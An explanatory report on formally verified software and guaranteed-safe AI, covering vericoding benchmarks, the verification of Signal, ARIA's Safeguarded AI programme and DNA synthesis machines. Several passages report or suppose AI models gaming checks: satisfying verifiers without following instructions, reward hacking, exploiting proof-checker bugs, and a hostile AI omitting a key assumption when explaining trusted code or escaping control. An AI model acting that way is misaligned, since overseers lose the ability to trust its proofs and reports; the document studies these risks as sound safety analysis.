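| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
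|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | 44.3% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% |

Tegmark usually cites 82%, 44% and 27%, which count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Someone who used only the best model would get the lower figures. The differences between languages probably have several causes. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the AI must choose the steps itself. Verus must also account for machine details such as integer overflow.

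Tegmark also cites a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year for the easier job of verifying a program that somebody has already written. The 68% is for a single model in 2024, while the 96% is for several models together. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, still a large improvement.

Programs in the benchmark typically need fewer than 100 lines, and longer solutions were less likely to be correct. The models did especially badly on 62 tasks involving arithmetic with very large numbers, which much of cryptography depends on. Together, the models solved 30 of these tasks in Dafny but only 3 in Verus.

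Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of the successful solutions by hand. The specification was too weak in about 9% of them, and the translation was poor in another 15%. So even for programs that fit on a page or two, the AI had correctly proved something other than what people intended in roughly a quarter of its successes.

### Correct but too slow

Results from 2026 are mixed. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and described vericoding as "far from solved". GPT-5.3 Codex, given eight rounds to repair its mistakes, solved 43% of the problems in Dafny and 12% each in Verus and Lean. Some models also satisfied the verifier without following the instructions. Excluding such solutions lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny by about 15%.

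*AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes verified programs for competition problems. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, the agent produced 52 programs that passed verification. Only 6 of these passed the competition's tests, while 44 took too long and 2 used too much memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, which is what a proof of correctness should achieve. But the specifications didn't mention speed, so slow programs could pass verification. A pump that must respond within a second would need a specification that covers speed as well as correctness.

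A proof about data compression has a similar weakness. In *Why Lean?*, Leo de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated the widely used compression library zlib into Lean, and the translation passed the library's tests. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original file. This is the property users care about most, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the program makes files smaller, and the evidence for that comes from tests.

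Other figures suggest that AI already saves experts a lot of time. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, reports that a proof about a safety checker for the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it. A small model had less success with cryptographic code. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, a March 2026 talk by Theodore Ehrenborg, reports that GPT-5-mini replicated 17 of 65 existing proofs about functions from a library in actual use. Some of these functions take a human expert days to verify.

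### How much of Signal is verified?

The most ambitious attempt to verify software in everyday use is Signal's, a messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. Its developers used formal methods before AI could help much. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how the company Cryspen helped Signal analyse and improve a new method of agreeing on secret keys, and later worked on a method of renewing them. Signal re-runs its formal verification every time a developer submits a change, according to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol layer*.

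In November 2025 Tegmark said that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying Signal, which would become "the first ever formally verified messaging app". In April 2026 the foundation, Signal and Lean FRO began a joint public project called Signal Shot. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes the project's goal as verifying both the protocol and the app.

*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) presented the plan for verifying Signal. One group would specify what an attacker can do and prove that the protocol is secure against those attacks. Another would translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove that individual functions meet their specifications. The next stage would be to prove that the functions together carry out the protocol. Later work would cover how sessions between users are managed and how several protocols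 interact. People write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs. In April the organisers were still asking volunteers to help with both.

Google DeepMind announced a much larger result in November 2026. In four weeks, its researchers and an AI system called AlphaProof Code proved security properties of libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption. The properties include keeping messages secret before and after an attacker temporarily compromises a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that such work historically takes expert teams years. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification of parts of Signal sped up the analysis.

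The proof of Signal's encryption protocol covers the compiled program that runs on an ARM processor. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the proof uses about 1.2 million lines of Lean to reason about the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the processor's instructions carry it out.

Verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler or any tool that translates source code for verification. Such translation tools can be a weakness. Symbolic Software's *Applied Cryptography* mentions five demonstration attacks that exploit differences between deployed cryptographic code and the models that the translation tool hax produced from it.

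DeepMind's proof depends on a description of how the processor and the operating system behave. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, this description and the specifications total about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That is about three times the size of the original seL4 kernel. The proof also assumes that low-level cryptographic functions work correctly, and it doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone. Tegmark's verified messaging app would need much more than this proof.

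To test their specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code. Both times, the system proved that the changed program was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications aren't so weak that any program would meet them, although two bugs are a small sample.

Signal is also a favourable case because cryptographers had already worked out what security means. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), a list of ideas by Goldhaber and Omohundro, had experience in cryptography and recalled that the field had taken decades to define much simpler concepts than AI safety. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind, quoted in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

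### Three components and one battery

Even if all the world's software were verified, it would still be unclear what the proofs establish together. Computer scientists have a standard method for combining them, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers prove that each component guarantees a certain behavior if its surroundings meet certain assumptions, then show that the other components' guarantees imply those assumptions.

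Suppose an insulin pump's sensor, controller and motor all run on one battery. If the motor runs for too long, the voltage drops and the sensor gives wrong readings.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The motor has run for at most 1 second since the last reading. | The reading is within 10 mg/dL of the patient's blood sugar. |
| Controller | The reading is within 10 mg/dL of the patient's blood sugar. | It orders insulin only if blood sugar is at least 90 mg/dL, and at most 0.1 unit at a time. |
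| Motor | The order is for at most 0.1 unit. | It delivers only what the controller ordered and runs for at most 1 second. |

The controller can meet its guarantee by ordering insulin only when the reading is at least 100. The engineers want to conclude that the pump never delivers insulin when the patient's blood sugar is below 90.

The components depend on one another in a circle, and circular reasoning of this kind can be worthless. If two people each promise to pay provided that the other pays, both keep their promises when neither pays. The argument about the pump works because each step relies only on earlier ones. The motor hasn't run before the first reading, so that reading is accurate. The first order is therefore safe and at most 0.1 unit, so the motor runs for at most a second. That makes the second reading accurate too, and the same steps apply to every later reading.

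The guarantees must be at least as strong as the assumptions that rely on them. If the motor's manufacturer has proved only that it never runs for more than 2 seconds, all three theorems are still true, but the argument fails at the second reading. Somebody must then build a better motor, prove a tighter limit for the existing one, or show that the sensor can tolerate 2 seconds.

Engineers can spot a mismatch like that by reading the specifications, but they can easily miss a connection that the specifications leave out. Suppose the pump also has a radio that uses the same battery to send readings to a phone. The engineers proved the sensor's guarantee in a model where only the motor drains the battery. During a long transmission, the voltage drops, the sensor reports 130 when the patient's blood sugar is 70, and the controller orders insulin. The engineers believed they had ruled this out,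 and every step in their proofs is correct, but their model left out the radio.

Three components have only 3 pairs that could affect each other unexpectedly, while 100 components have 4,950. A kernel like seL4 is most valuable in systems with many components, because it blocks every connection between programs except those the engineers allow, so they only have to examine the allowed ones. It can't block effects that components have on each other through heat or voltage.

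### Does the remaining error matter?

In the discussion of Ammann's response to critics, a researcher who works on GS AI defended the component approach in similar terms. The researcher argued that if every module and every pipe between modules has a guarantee, any remaining error must come from the world model or the specification. The researcher considered providing these guarantees an engineering problem with no great conceptual difficulty, and thought narrowing the specification gap would be harder but still easier than solving the conceptual problems in other approaches to AI safety.

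DeepMind's result supports the claim about engineering. A job that used to take years took four weeks, and a mechanical check confirmed the result. The claim about where error remains is also correct, if a forgotten radio counts as an error in the world model and the trusted base counts as part of that model. But the two gaps where error remains may still be large.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks most of the danger lies in what verifying individual components leaves out. In his comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, he described safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organisations around it. He therefore doesn't believe any of the proposed approaches guarantees safety.

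A stronger proof about Signal would not prevent harm that its specification permits. In March 2025 the US national security adviser accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes. The encryption worked, and Signal delivered the plans securely to everyone in the group, including the journalist. Signal would also protect the messages of an AI that used it to talk a bank employee into transferring money.

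Securing the helicopter's camera compartment was much easier than securing a general AI would be. The camera never has to steer, so the engineers could cut it off from the flight controls without losing any function. People want a general AI because it can write to them, run programs and spend money on their behalf. Cutting off those channels would make it safe, but it could no longer do what people want it for.

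Engineers can narrow such channels, though. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype tool for checking AI-written code. For every call to a dangerous function, the tool generates a condition that the AI must prove, so users don't have to write a formal specification themselves. Suppose a program may open files only in the folder "reports". A request for "reports/../passwords" leads out of that folder, because the two dots mean the folder above, and programmers often forget to exclude such requests. The AI has to prove that its program can never make one. In the researchers' case study, the AI managed this at the first attempt. It could still fill the reports with false numbers, because the condition only restricts which files the program opens.

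### The step without a method

For a closed device, there is a fairly clear path from verified components to a guarantee about the whole system. Engineers can verify the programs, match each program's assumptions to the guarantees of the others, isolate the programs with a verified kernel, and add models of physical parts such as the battery and motor. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose small demonstrations of this approach, such as a provably secure camera or communication network. Each step is laborious, and the physical models may be incomplete.

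Verifying components individually breaks down when one of them is a general AI, because proofs about the others depend on assumptions about how it behaves. Proving a useful guarantee about a large neural network is far beyond current verifiers. The engineers can instead assume nothing about the AI, as they did with the camera, but then the system is safe only if everything the AI could do through its permitted channels is harmless. Or they can add a gatekeeper that checks a proof for each output. Once outputs affect people or the physical world, component verification needs the kind of world model that Dalrymple's programme set out to build, and nobody has such a model of what people do after reading a message.

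A component proof easily meets the condition that Dalrymple and colleagues set for world models if its specification mentions very few effects, but widening the specification is difficult. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes research on how to show that a set of specifications is complete. This is an open problem and may not have a general solution.

Omohundro had suggested formalising social mechanisms such as prediction markets and new voting methods. The commenter with experience in cryptography objected that proving these are implemented correctly is feasible but doesn't prevent an AI from creating a biological weapon. The commenter therefore found it hard to see how Omohundro and Tegmark's plan could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest goals are only for the first stage. He argued that people could never fully trust the more ambitious contracts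 he and Tegmark want to build on top unless nobody could break the hardware and the software running on it was correct.

Verified components may be necessary for an end-to-end guarantee, but they could still leave the hardest part undone. Proponents disagree about whether the later stages will become feasible once the early ones exist. Omohundro expects AI systems to do most of the work. That seems reasonable for proofs, given the progress on Signal. It is less convincing for specifications, because an AI can suggest what people might want, but people still have to decide whether the suggestion is right.

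### Security work or AI safety?

Hatfield-Dodds raised a related objection to the component programme's purpose. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but that this couldn't replace work on AI safety. Commenting on Ammann's response, he wrote that better software security would be great but "it's not really an AI safety agenda", though he later clarified that it can be part of one.

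One of his reasons is that he doubts explicit programs can outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will go on using neural networks for those tasks and somebody will still have to deal with the risks. Tegmark answers with a conjecture about distilling networks into code. Cats can't turn any of their knowledge into programs, while people can turn a modest fraction of theirs, and Tegmark expects this fraction to keep growing with intelligence. But a cat and a person are only two examples, and even very good programmers can't write down how they recognise a face.

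Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an AI that only provides tools won't remain a tool. Somebody will ask it which action would be best, have it express the answer as commands for a robot, and put the request in a loop. Omohundro replies that an AI should have to prove its plan safe before the plan can affect anything dangerous. Another critic thinks this requirement would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

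Other replies concern what attackers could do if security is bad. One commenter imagined a developer building an AI well-behaved and powerful enough to help the world slow down dangerous AI development. A hostile state that stole a copy could use it to defeat that plan, and the commenter believes leading developers are nowhere near able to prevent such a theft. Another added that secure software helps people keep an untrusted AI under control, since the AI would have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

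Ammann makes a different argument, that proofs favour defenders in a way that ordinary bug-finding doesn't. An AI that finds bugs is just as useful to attackers. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs and the defender's AI has an independent 99% chance of finding each one. The chance that it misses at least one is about 63%, and one may be all the attacker needs. A proof can rule out every bug of a certain kind. Ammann therefore thinks verified software could end the race between attackers and defenders. That is too strong, because attackers can turn to the hardware, the specification or the employees, but verified software would take away one of their easiest routes.

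These replies make a good case that security supports AI safety, which Hatfield-Dodds accepts, but they don't answer his claim that security is no substitute for making AI systems themselves safe. An AI with verified software around it is harder to steal and has fewer ways to escape, but it can still give its legitimate users disastrous advice.

### A bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber found a way to test part of their disagreement. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt the project or that the attempt would fail.

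A lock is a good test because it is tiny compared with a power grid or an AI, yet a proof about it must still account for real metal and a clever opponent. An ordinary lock with five pins and ten possible heights for each has 100,000 different keys. But a picker can tell when a single pin is at the right height, so finding the heights one pin at a time takes at most 50 attempts. Omohundro suggests separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, so that nothing a picker can touch contains information about the correct key.

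Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. The terms they agreed in the discussion of the list are as follows:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the locks do exist, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if somebody succeeds.
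- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that resist picking, and the pickers may study it in advance.
- If it remains unclear whether anyone made the locks, or no credible attempt takes place, each gives half his stake to charity.

The two left disputes to the team behind the website LessWrong, where they made the bet. The specification gap appeared before anyone had designed a lock. One commenter had asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. Another thought it pointless to settle this beforehand, because defining what it means to pick a lock is a large part of the problem.

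Goldhaber later wrote that he put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might still speed things up. At these stakes he needs about a 9% chance of winning to break even, ignoring draws. The bet was still open in July 2026.

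## Why did the British Safeguarded AI programme change what it verifies?

ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to test Dalrymple's plan for verifying AI controllers against models of the physical world. Since late 2025, Safeguarded AI has moved much closer to the component programme, and its new funding for applications goes to proofs about security software.

### An award that nobody won

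The original programme had three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. The tools included languages for writing world models and specifications, and a proof checker. The machine-learning part would adapt frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, to write world models, search for proofs and train verifiable controllers. Dalrymple meant each part to answer a different doubt: that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to satisfy such a specification would be competitive, or that anyone would use the result.

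The applications part began with nine research teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning part, ARIA paid a few teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. ARIA then offered an £18 million grant to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

No organisation got the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

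In early 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on cyber-physical applications (physical systems that software controls) and turned to cybersecurity. Existing application projects could continue to their scheduled end. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

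Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Nora Ammann its director. ARIA says the change was his decision and that she had effectively been running the programme alongside him. In May she set out the new plan in *Programme Thesis v2.0* (2026).

### ARIA's reasons

Dalrymple's main reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected. He said that every frontier model of the previous year had surprised him, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete, had also exceeded expectations. If AI will change society sooner, the programme needs results sooner. This is a good argument for starting with software, because people can test new software much faster than a new way of running a power grid.

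Ammann's thesis claims that an hour's work by AI agents now yields more software than teams of people once produced in months. Its example is a model that recreated a 16,000-line program by itself, a task estimated to take 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering effort. That is much less work than a team does in months, so the example doesn't support so strong a claim.

ARIA also expected others to develop the machine learning it had planned to pay for, even without its funding. This is convincing for proof search, which AI companies have their own reasons to improve, and Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal a year later support it. Dalrymple hopes to encourage this work by releasing the programme's tools openly, because AI companies want hard new tasks to train their models on. ARIA's expectation is less convincing for controllers. The cancelled part of the programme would have trained neural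 networks to be easy to verify, and companies that sell chatbots and coding agents have little reason to do that.

The 2024 plan would have kept the machine-learning work secret, under strict non-disclosure agreements, because the work could make AI easier to misuse. But if several companies are about to develop the same abilities, keeping them secret in one British organisation protects people much less.

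ARIA's reason for dropping the cyber-physical phase is harder to follow. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI. Customers would get a verified product for a particular task, such as a grid controller, instead of a chat window that accepts any request. This would have mattered most if developers had kept their most dangerous models away from the public. ARIA says that rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". People can use dual-use AI for harm as well as good. But rapid progress alone can't falsify this hypothesis, because how capable a model is doesn't determine who may use it. ARIA doesn't say which releases it had in mind, or whether "openly available" means that anyone can use a model or that anyone can download it.

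Ammann also writes in her thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She doesn't explain why, and the interview she refers readers to doesn't cover it. Such a consensus had been Dalrymple's most ambitious hope, and a later edition of his thesis from ARIA added ideas for joint working groups and coordinated funding with other countries.

Faster AI progress may partly explain the change. In Dalrymple's model, developers had reason to agree if verified AI produced more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. He was looking for applications worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but one worth £300 million reaches 5% only if unrestricted AI is worth no more than £6 billion a year. As unrestricted AI becomes more valuable, it would take many more verified applications to keep an agreement attractive.

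### The same power grid, a different proof

| | Dalrymple's thesis (2024) | Ammann's thesis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What is verified? | AI controllers for physical systems | Security software first, then hardware and physical systems |
| Against which model? | An audited model of the controller's surroundings | At first, a description of the program, the machine it runs on and the attacker |
| Who is protected? | People whom the controller could harm, and eventually everyone threatened by rogue AI | People who depend on software that attackers target |
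| By when? | A demonstration within the programme, and acceptable risk from rogue AI in less than 15 years | Verified systems by the end of 2027, with no date for the wider goal |

Under the original plan, for example, a verifier would prove that an AI controller keeps the load on every line of a power grid within its limit, except with some small probability. After the plan changed, Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. It would protect the connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send messages over the internet that once travelled through dedicated wires.

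A proof about the firewall doesn't need a model of how people use electricity, so the model gap is much smaller. The verified firewall would also protect the grid from both human and AI attackers. But it wouldn't stop the grid's own controller from overloading a line, which the original proof was meant to rule out.

The programme has kept much of its mathematics. Specifications can still limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, a baseline that would make an overdose acceptable for a patient who needs insulin. The modelling language is still meant to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann's thesis still calls for supermartingale certificates like the one for the water tank, including certificates that are neural networks. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Abate and Giacobbe's work on certificates was still active in September 2026, while several other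 theory projects had closed.

Physical systems also remain a later goal. As the tools mature, Ammann wants to apply them to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices. Some of these systems would combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate would cover how the three behave together.

For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A checker might prove, for example, that an epidemic model never has more infected people than inhabitants. That would catch some serious mistakes, but the forecast could still be wrong.

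The new plan drops the gatekeeper as an agreed condition for deploying powerful AI. Ammann's thesis mentions gatekeepers only in describing the original plan, which would not have allowed an AI system to act without a proof. Under the new plan, other people's AI systems may act without any proof, and verified software limits the damage they can do.

### How far do people have to trust the agents?

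In 2024 Dalrymple wrote that techniques for making existing AI models safer without changing their basic structure bring some benefit but "empirically cannot be relied upon to ensure safety", even in combination. His plan therefore used AI of more than roughly human-level ability only where a proof checker could check the results, and not for the world model or the specification.

Ammann's thesis doesn't repeat that limit. Ammann assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but adds that how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the thesis's open questions is whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

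A proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but it can't check the parts that no proof covers. DeepMind's proof about Signal rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. If a reviewer can examine 200 lines a day, reading them all takes 130 working days. An AI that explains the lines could save most of that time, but a hostile one could leave out of its explanation the single assumption that makes the theorem worthless.

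The programme is funding new ways for people to audit such material, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. This would help most if a different AI, or an ordinary program, looked for these. If the agent that wrote the specification also chooses which edge cases to show, the people checking it still depend on its honesty.

In the November interview, Dalrymple didn't say how far he would now rely on alignment trained into a model. He argued that requiring an AI to supply proofs, not just pass tests, makes it much harder for it to "reward hack", or earn its reward without doing the task properly. He also wanted the tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks. ARIA doesn't give more trustworthy alignment training as a reason for its change of plan.

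### What £20 million is supposed to buy

In *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (May 2026), ARIA offered £20 million for the new work. It sought three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, and an independent "red team" to try to break it. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post about the call for proposals, asks whether current tools are ready for an effort on the scale of Y2K, the worldwide repair of computer systems before the year 2000.

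Possible targets include operating systems, browsers and the software that runs AI models, where a break-in could let someone steal a model's weights. ARIA also wants teams to verify proof checkers. An AI that searches for proofs may find and exploit a bug in the checker, so even this small part of the trusted base needs more scrutiny than before.

The call argues that proofs can let defenders win in "pure cyber", which it defines as attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. If engineers specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". That is true only if the description of the machine is complete. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program runs ordinary instructions that change memory it never writes to. The call acknowledges that attackers will move to lower layers of the machine and proposes eventually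 extending proofs down to the hardware, but says that in many cases nobody has yet written the formal descriptions this requires.

Even perfect software would not prevent most of the damage from cyberattacks. The call cites estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year and that purely technical attacks cause 30 to 40% of this damage. The other 60 to 70% involves methods such as phishing, manipulating employees or compromising suppliers, and some attackers would switch to these if software became harder to attack. The remaining benefit would still be very large, and ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on the other methods.

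One of the call's examples involves WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections between devices. Many organisations manage these connections with separate software, called a control plane, that tells each device which others it may reach. A team could prove that only authorised devices can reach what the organisation's policy allows them to reach, and that this stays true whenever somebody adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access.

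Suppose an engineer's laptop is allowed to connect to three pumping stations. When she leaves the company, two stations receive the new settings but the third keeps the old ones, so whoever has the laptop can still reach the third. A proof that covers only the normal state of the network would miss this, so the theorem has to cover withdrawing access too. The proof would still assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company has identified people correctly. If an impostor persuades the company to register him as an employee, the control plane will give him access without violating the theorem.

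The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a system, one for the red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The programme had room for at most eight cycles between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. ARIA expected a team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million over eight cycles, out of an award of roughly £3 million.

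The red team has only one week to attack every system, while the hackers in the HACMS helicopter test had six weeks. But it can watch the blue teams while they build, and it can use AI. Its reports could also reveal whether the specification left out an important attack, which no proof can do. ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for such omissions too.

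ARIA now says it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to Android code. That is more than the call planned, even if the red team is one of the eight. At the call's minimum amounts, seven blue teams (£2.5 million each) and a red team (£2 million) would cost £19.5 million, almost the whole budget. ARIA's public information is inconsistent. On 3 December 2026, ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months".

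More blue teams can apply on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* listed 31 October as the first cut-off and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants of the result, and said ARIA might make no awards in a given round. In early December, ARIA had not yet set dates for the next round.

### Retreat or reordering?

The programme's guarantees now cover less, but the individual guarantees have, if anything, become stronger. ARIA's 2025 call for the machine-learning part accepted asymptotic guarantees, whereas the cybersecurity call requires machine-checked proofs. A proof about a firewall also avoids most of the uncertainty in a model of a whole grid.

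ARIA describes the change as a new route to the same destination and says that its conviction in the vision is unchanged. The programme is still funding a modelling language for continuous, uncertain physical systems, which supports this description, because verifying firewalls alone would hardly require one. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, engineers may be able to return to grids with much better tools than they would have had in 2025.

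The description is less accurate for the doubts that the original programme was meant to answer. The new projects can show that people will adopt verified software, and the theory work may make it easier to specify safety in the physical world. But the programme no longer funds the planned test of whether a verifiable AI controller can compete with an unverified one. Whether it could compete was perhaps the most important doubt for developers, who would have to give up unrestricted AI in return for guarantees.

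The programme also has little time left to return to physical systems. The cybersecurity projects run until the end of November 2027, and the programme ends a month later. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme has ended. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

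ARIA's reasons also have different implications for the original plan. Faster progress and machine learning advances that will happen anyway are reasons to pursue the same aim in a different order. But if dangerous AI is already openly available and governments won't agree on gatekeepers, better proofs alone can't restore the plan. A verified grid controller in 2028 would show that Dalrymple's method works, but developers could still deploy their most powerful AI without it.

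## What would each programme prove about a DNA synthesis machine?

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA from a sequence that its user enters. Several proponents and critics of GS AI have argued about it, which makes it an unusually clear example of how much their guarantees differ.

Tegmark and Omohundro introduced the example with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to create and spread a virus. They want proof requirements to stop such an attack at every stage. An AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", a synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and a drone would not take off without one.

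Dalrymple and colleagues repeat the challenge in two forms. In their section on specifications, they mention synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" and count them among the easy early projects that need no complex specification or world model. Later they describe an AI that would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit. That verification would require a model of how molecular structures relate to disease, and the AI would also have to recognise and accept sequences that benefit people's health.

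Dickson directed his argument about simulating a whole human body against the ambitious version. He added in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a virus is only one of many ways a sequence can do harm. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal similarly, and said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it called for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

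A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had refuted a broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, and quoted their phrase about certain pathogens. That phrase does make a narrower claim, but Dickson had quoted a different passage of theirs, which makes the broad one.

### A list of approved sequences

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for determining which sequences are safe for people. Their phrase "provably safe for humans" suggests otherwise, at least for the AI that designs molecules, so the critics' reading was reasonable. In Omohundro's version, a biosafety board decides which sequences are safe, much as committees already approve risky laboratory work, and signs each one cryptographically. The machine makes only sequences with a valid signature. If A is the set of approved sequences, the theorem is

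if the machine makes s, then s is in A.

This doesn't mention viruses, cells or people. The proof needs a model of the machine and its tamper-proof hardware, but not of a human body, so Dickson's argument about simulation doesn't apply. It also meets the modest version of the challenge, because if a computer compares A with a list of pathogens and finds no overlap, the machine can't make any pathogen on that list.

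To conclude that the machine never makes anything harmful, one also needs to know that everything in A is harmless. The board judges this but doesn't prove it. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make that sequence and the theorem will still be true. Tegmark asked for proof that harm is physically impossible. The approved list only makes it impossible for the machine to break the board's rule, and that too depends on the hardware and the signatures.

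Another commenter, who favours proof-carrying code, explained why harmlessness is much harder to prove. Programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. To prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would have to describe everything that could go wrong elsewhere, and biology is far less well understood than databases.

The main drawback of the approved list is that the machine refuses every harmless sequence the board hasn't seen. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^30, or about 1.2 × 10^18, possible sequences of 30 letters. A board that approved a million a day would need about three billion years to approve them all. The board only has to approve sequences that people order, but researchers often want ones nobody has ordered before.

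A laboratory that wants to compare 1,000 versions of a harmless enzyme would need 1,000 signatures from the board, or one for a rule that covers them all. The rule would save time, but the board would be vouching for sequences it had never examined and would have to predict what they do.

In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects, Hatfield-Dodds asked what a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory could look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt works on making DNA synthesis secure, so a strict list of sequences could obstruct people who are trying to prevent misuse. Omohundro suggests that a regulatory committee overseeing new research could also sign sequences. This would help, but researchers would have to wait for the committee.

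Another of Dickson's objections does apply to the approved list. Even if the proof is correct, a buyer may be unable to tell whether it describes the machine on the bench. The factory may have made a mistake or added a backdoor, and checking every wire may be impossible in practice. Dickson therefore expects any such proof to require intensive, continuous physical inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that this project needs little biology, but building a machine that must resist tampering by its own owner is not an easy place to start.

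### Showing that a virus can't infect anyone

Ammann accepts the challenge of proving something about people. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so she considers it enough to prove that it can't enter them. She doesn't try to predict how often a particular person would cough after catching a virus.

She proposes pairing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether each pair could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a tiny patch of a cell's surface. If no pair can let the virus in, it can't infect people.

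The check refuses anything that might enter a cell, whether or not it would do harm there. This is a sound over-approximation if the model includes every possible way into a cell. Ammann acknowledges that the check would rule out some helpful gene therapies, but she accepts this in exchange for a condition that might be provable.

She has greatly reduced the simulation needed, but the model still has to be extremely reliable. For illustration, 10 viral proteins and 1,000 surface proteins would make 10,000 pairs. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly clearing each pair, the chance that it wrongly clears at least one is at most 1%. Lowering that overall limit to one in a million would require a limit of one in ten billion for each pair.

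Better physics alone wouldn't achieve that. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that researchers must infer from data. Whether a virus can infect people depends on such facts too, and the model must cover everyone the virus might reach, not just a typical person.

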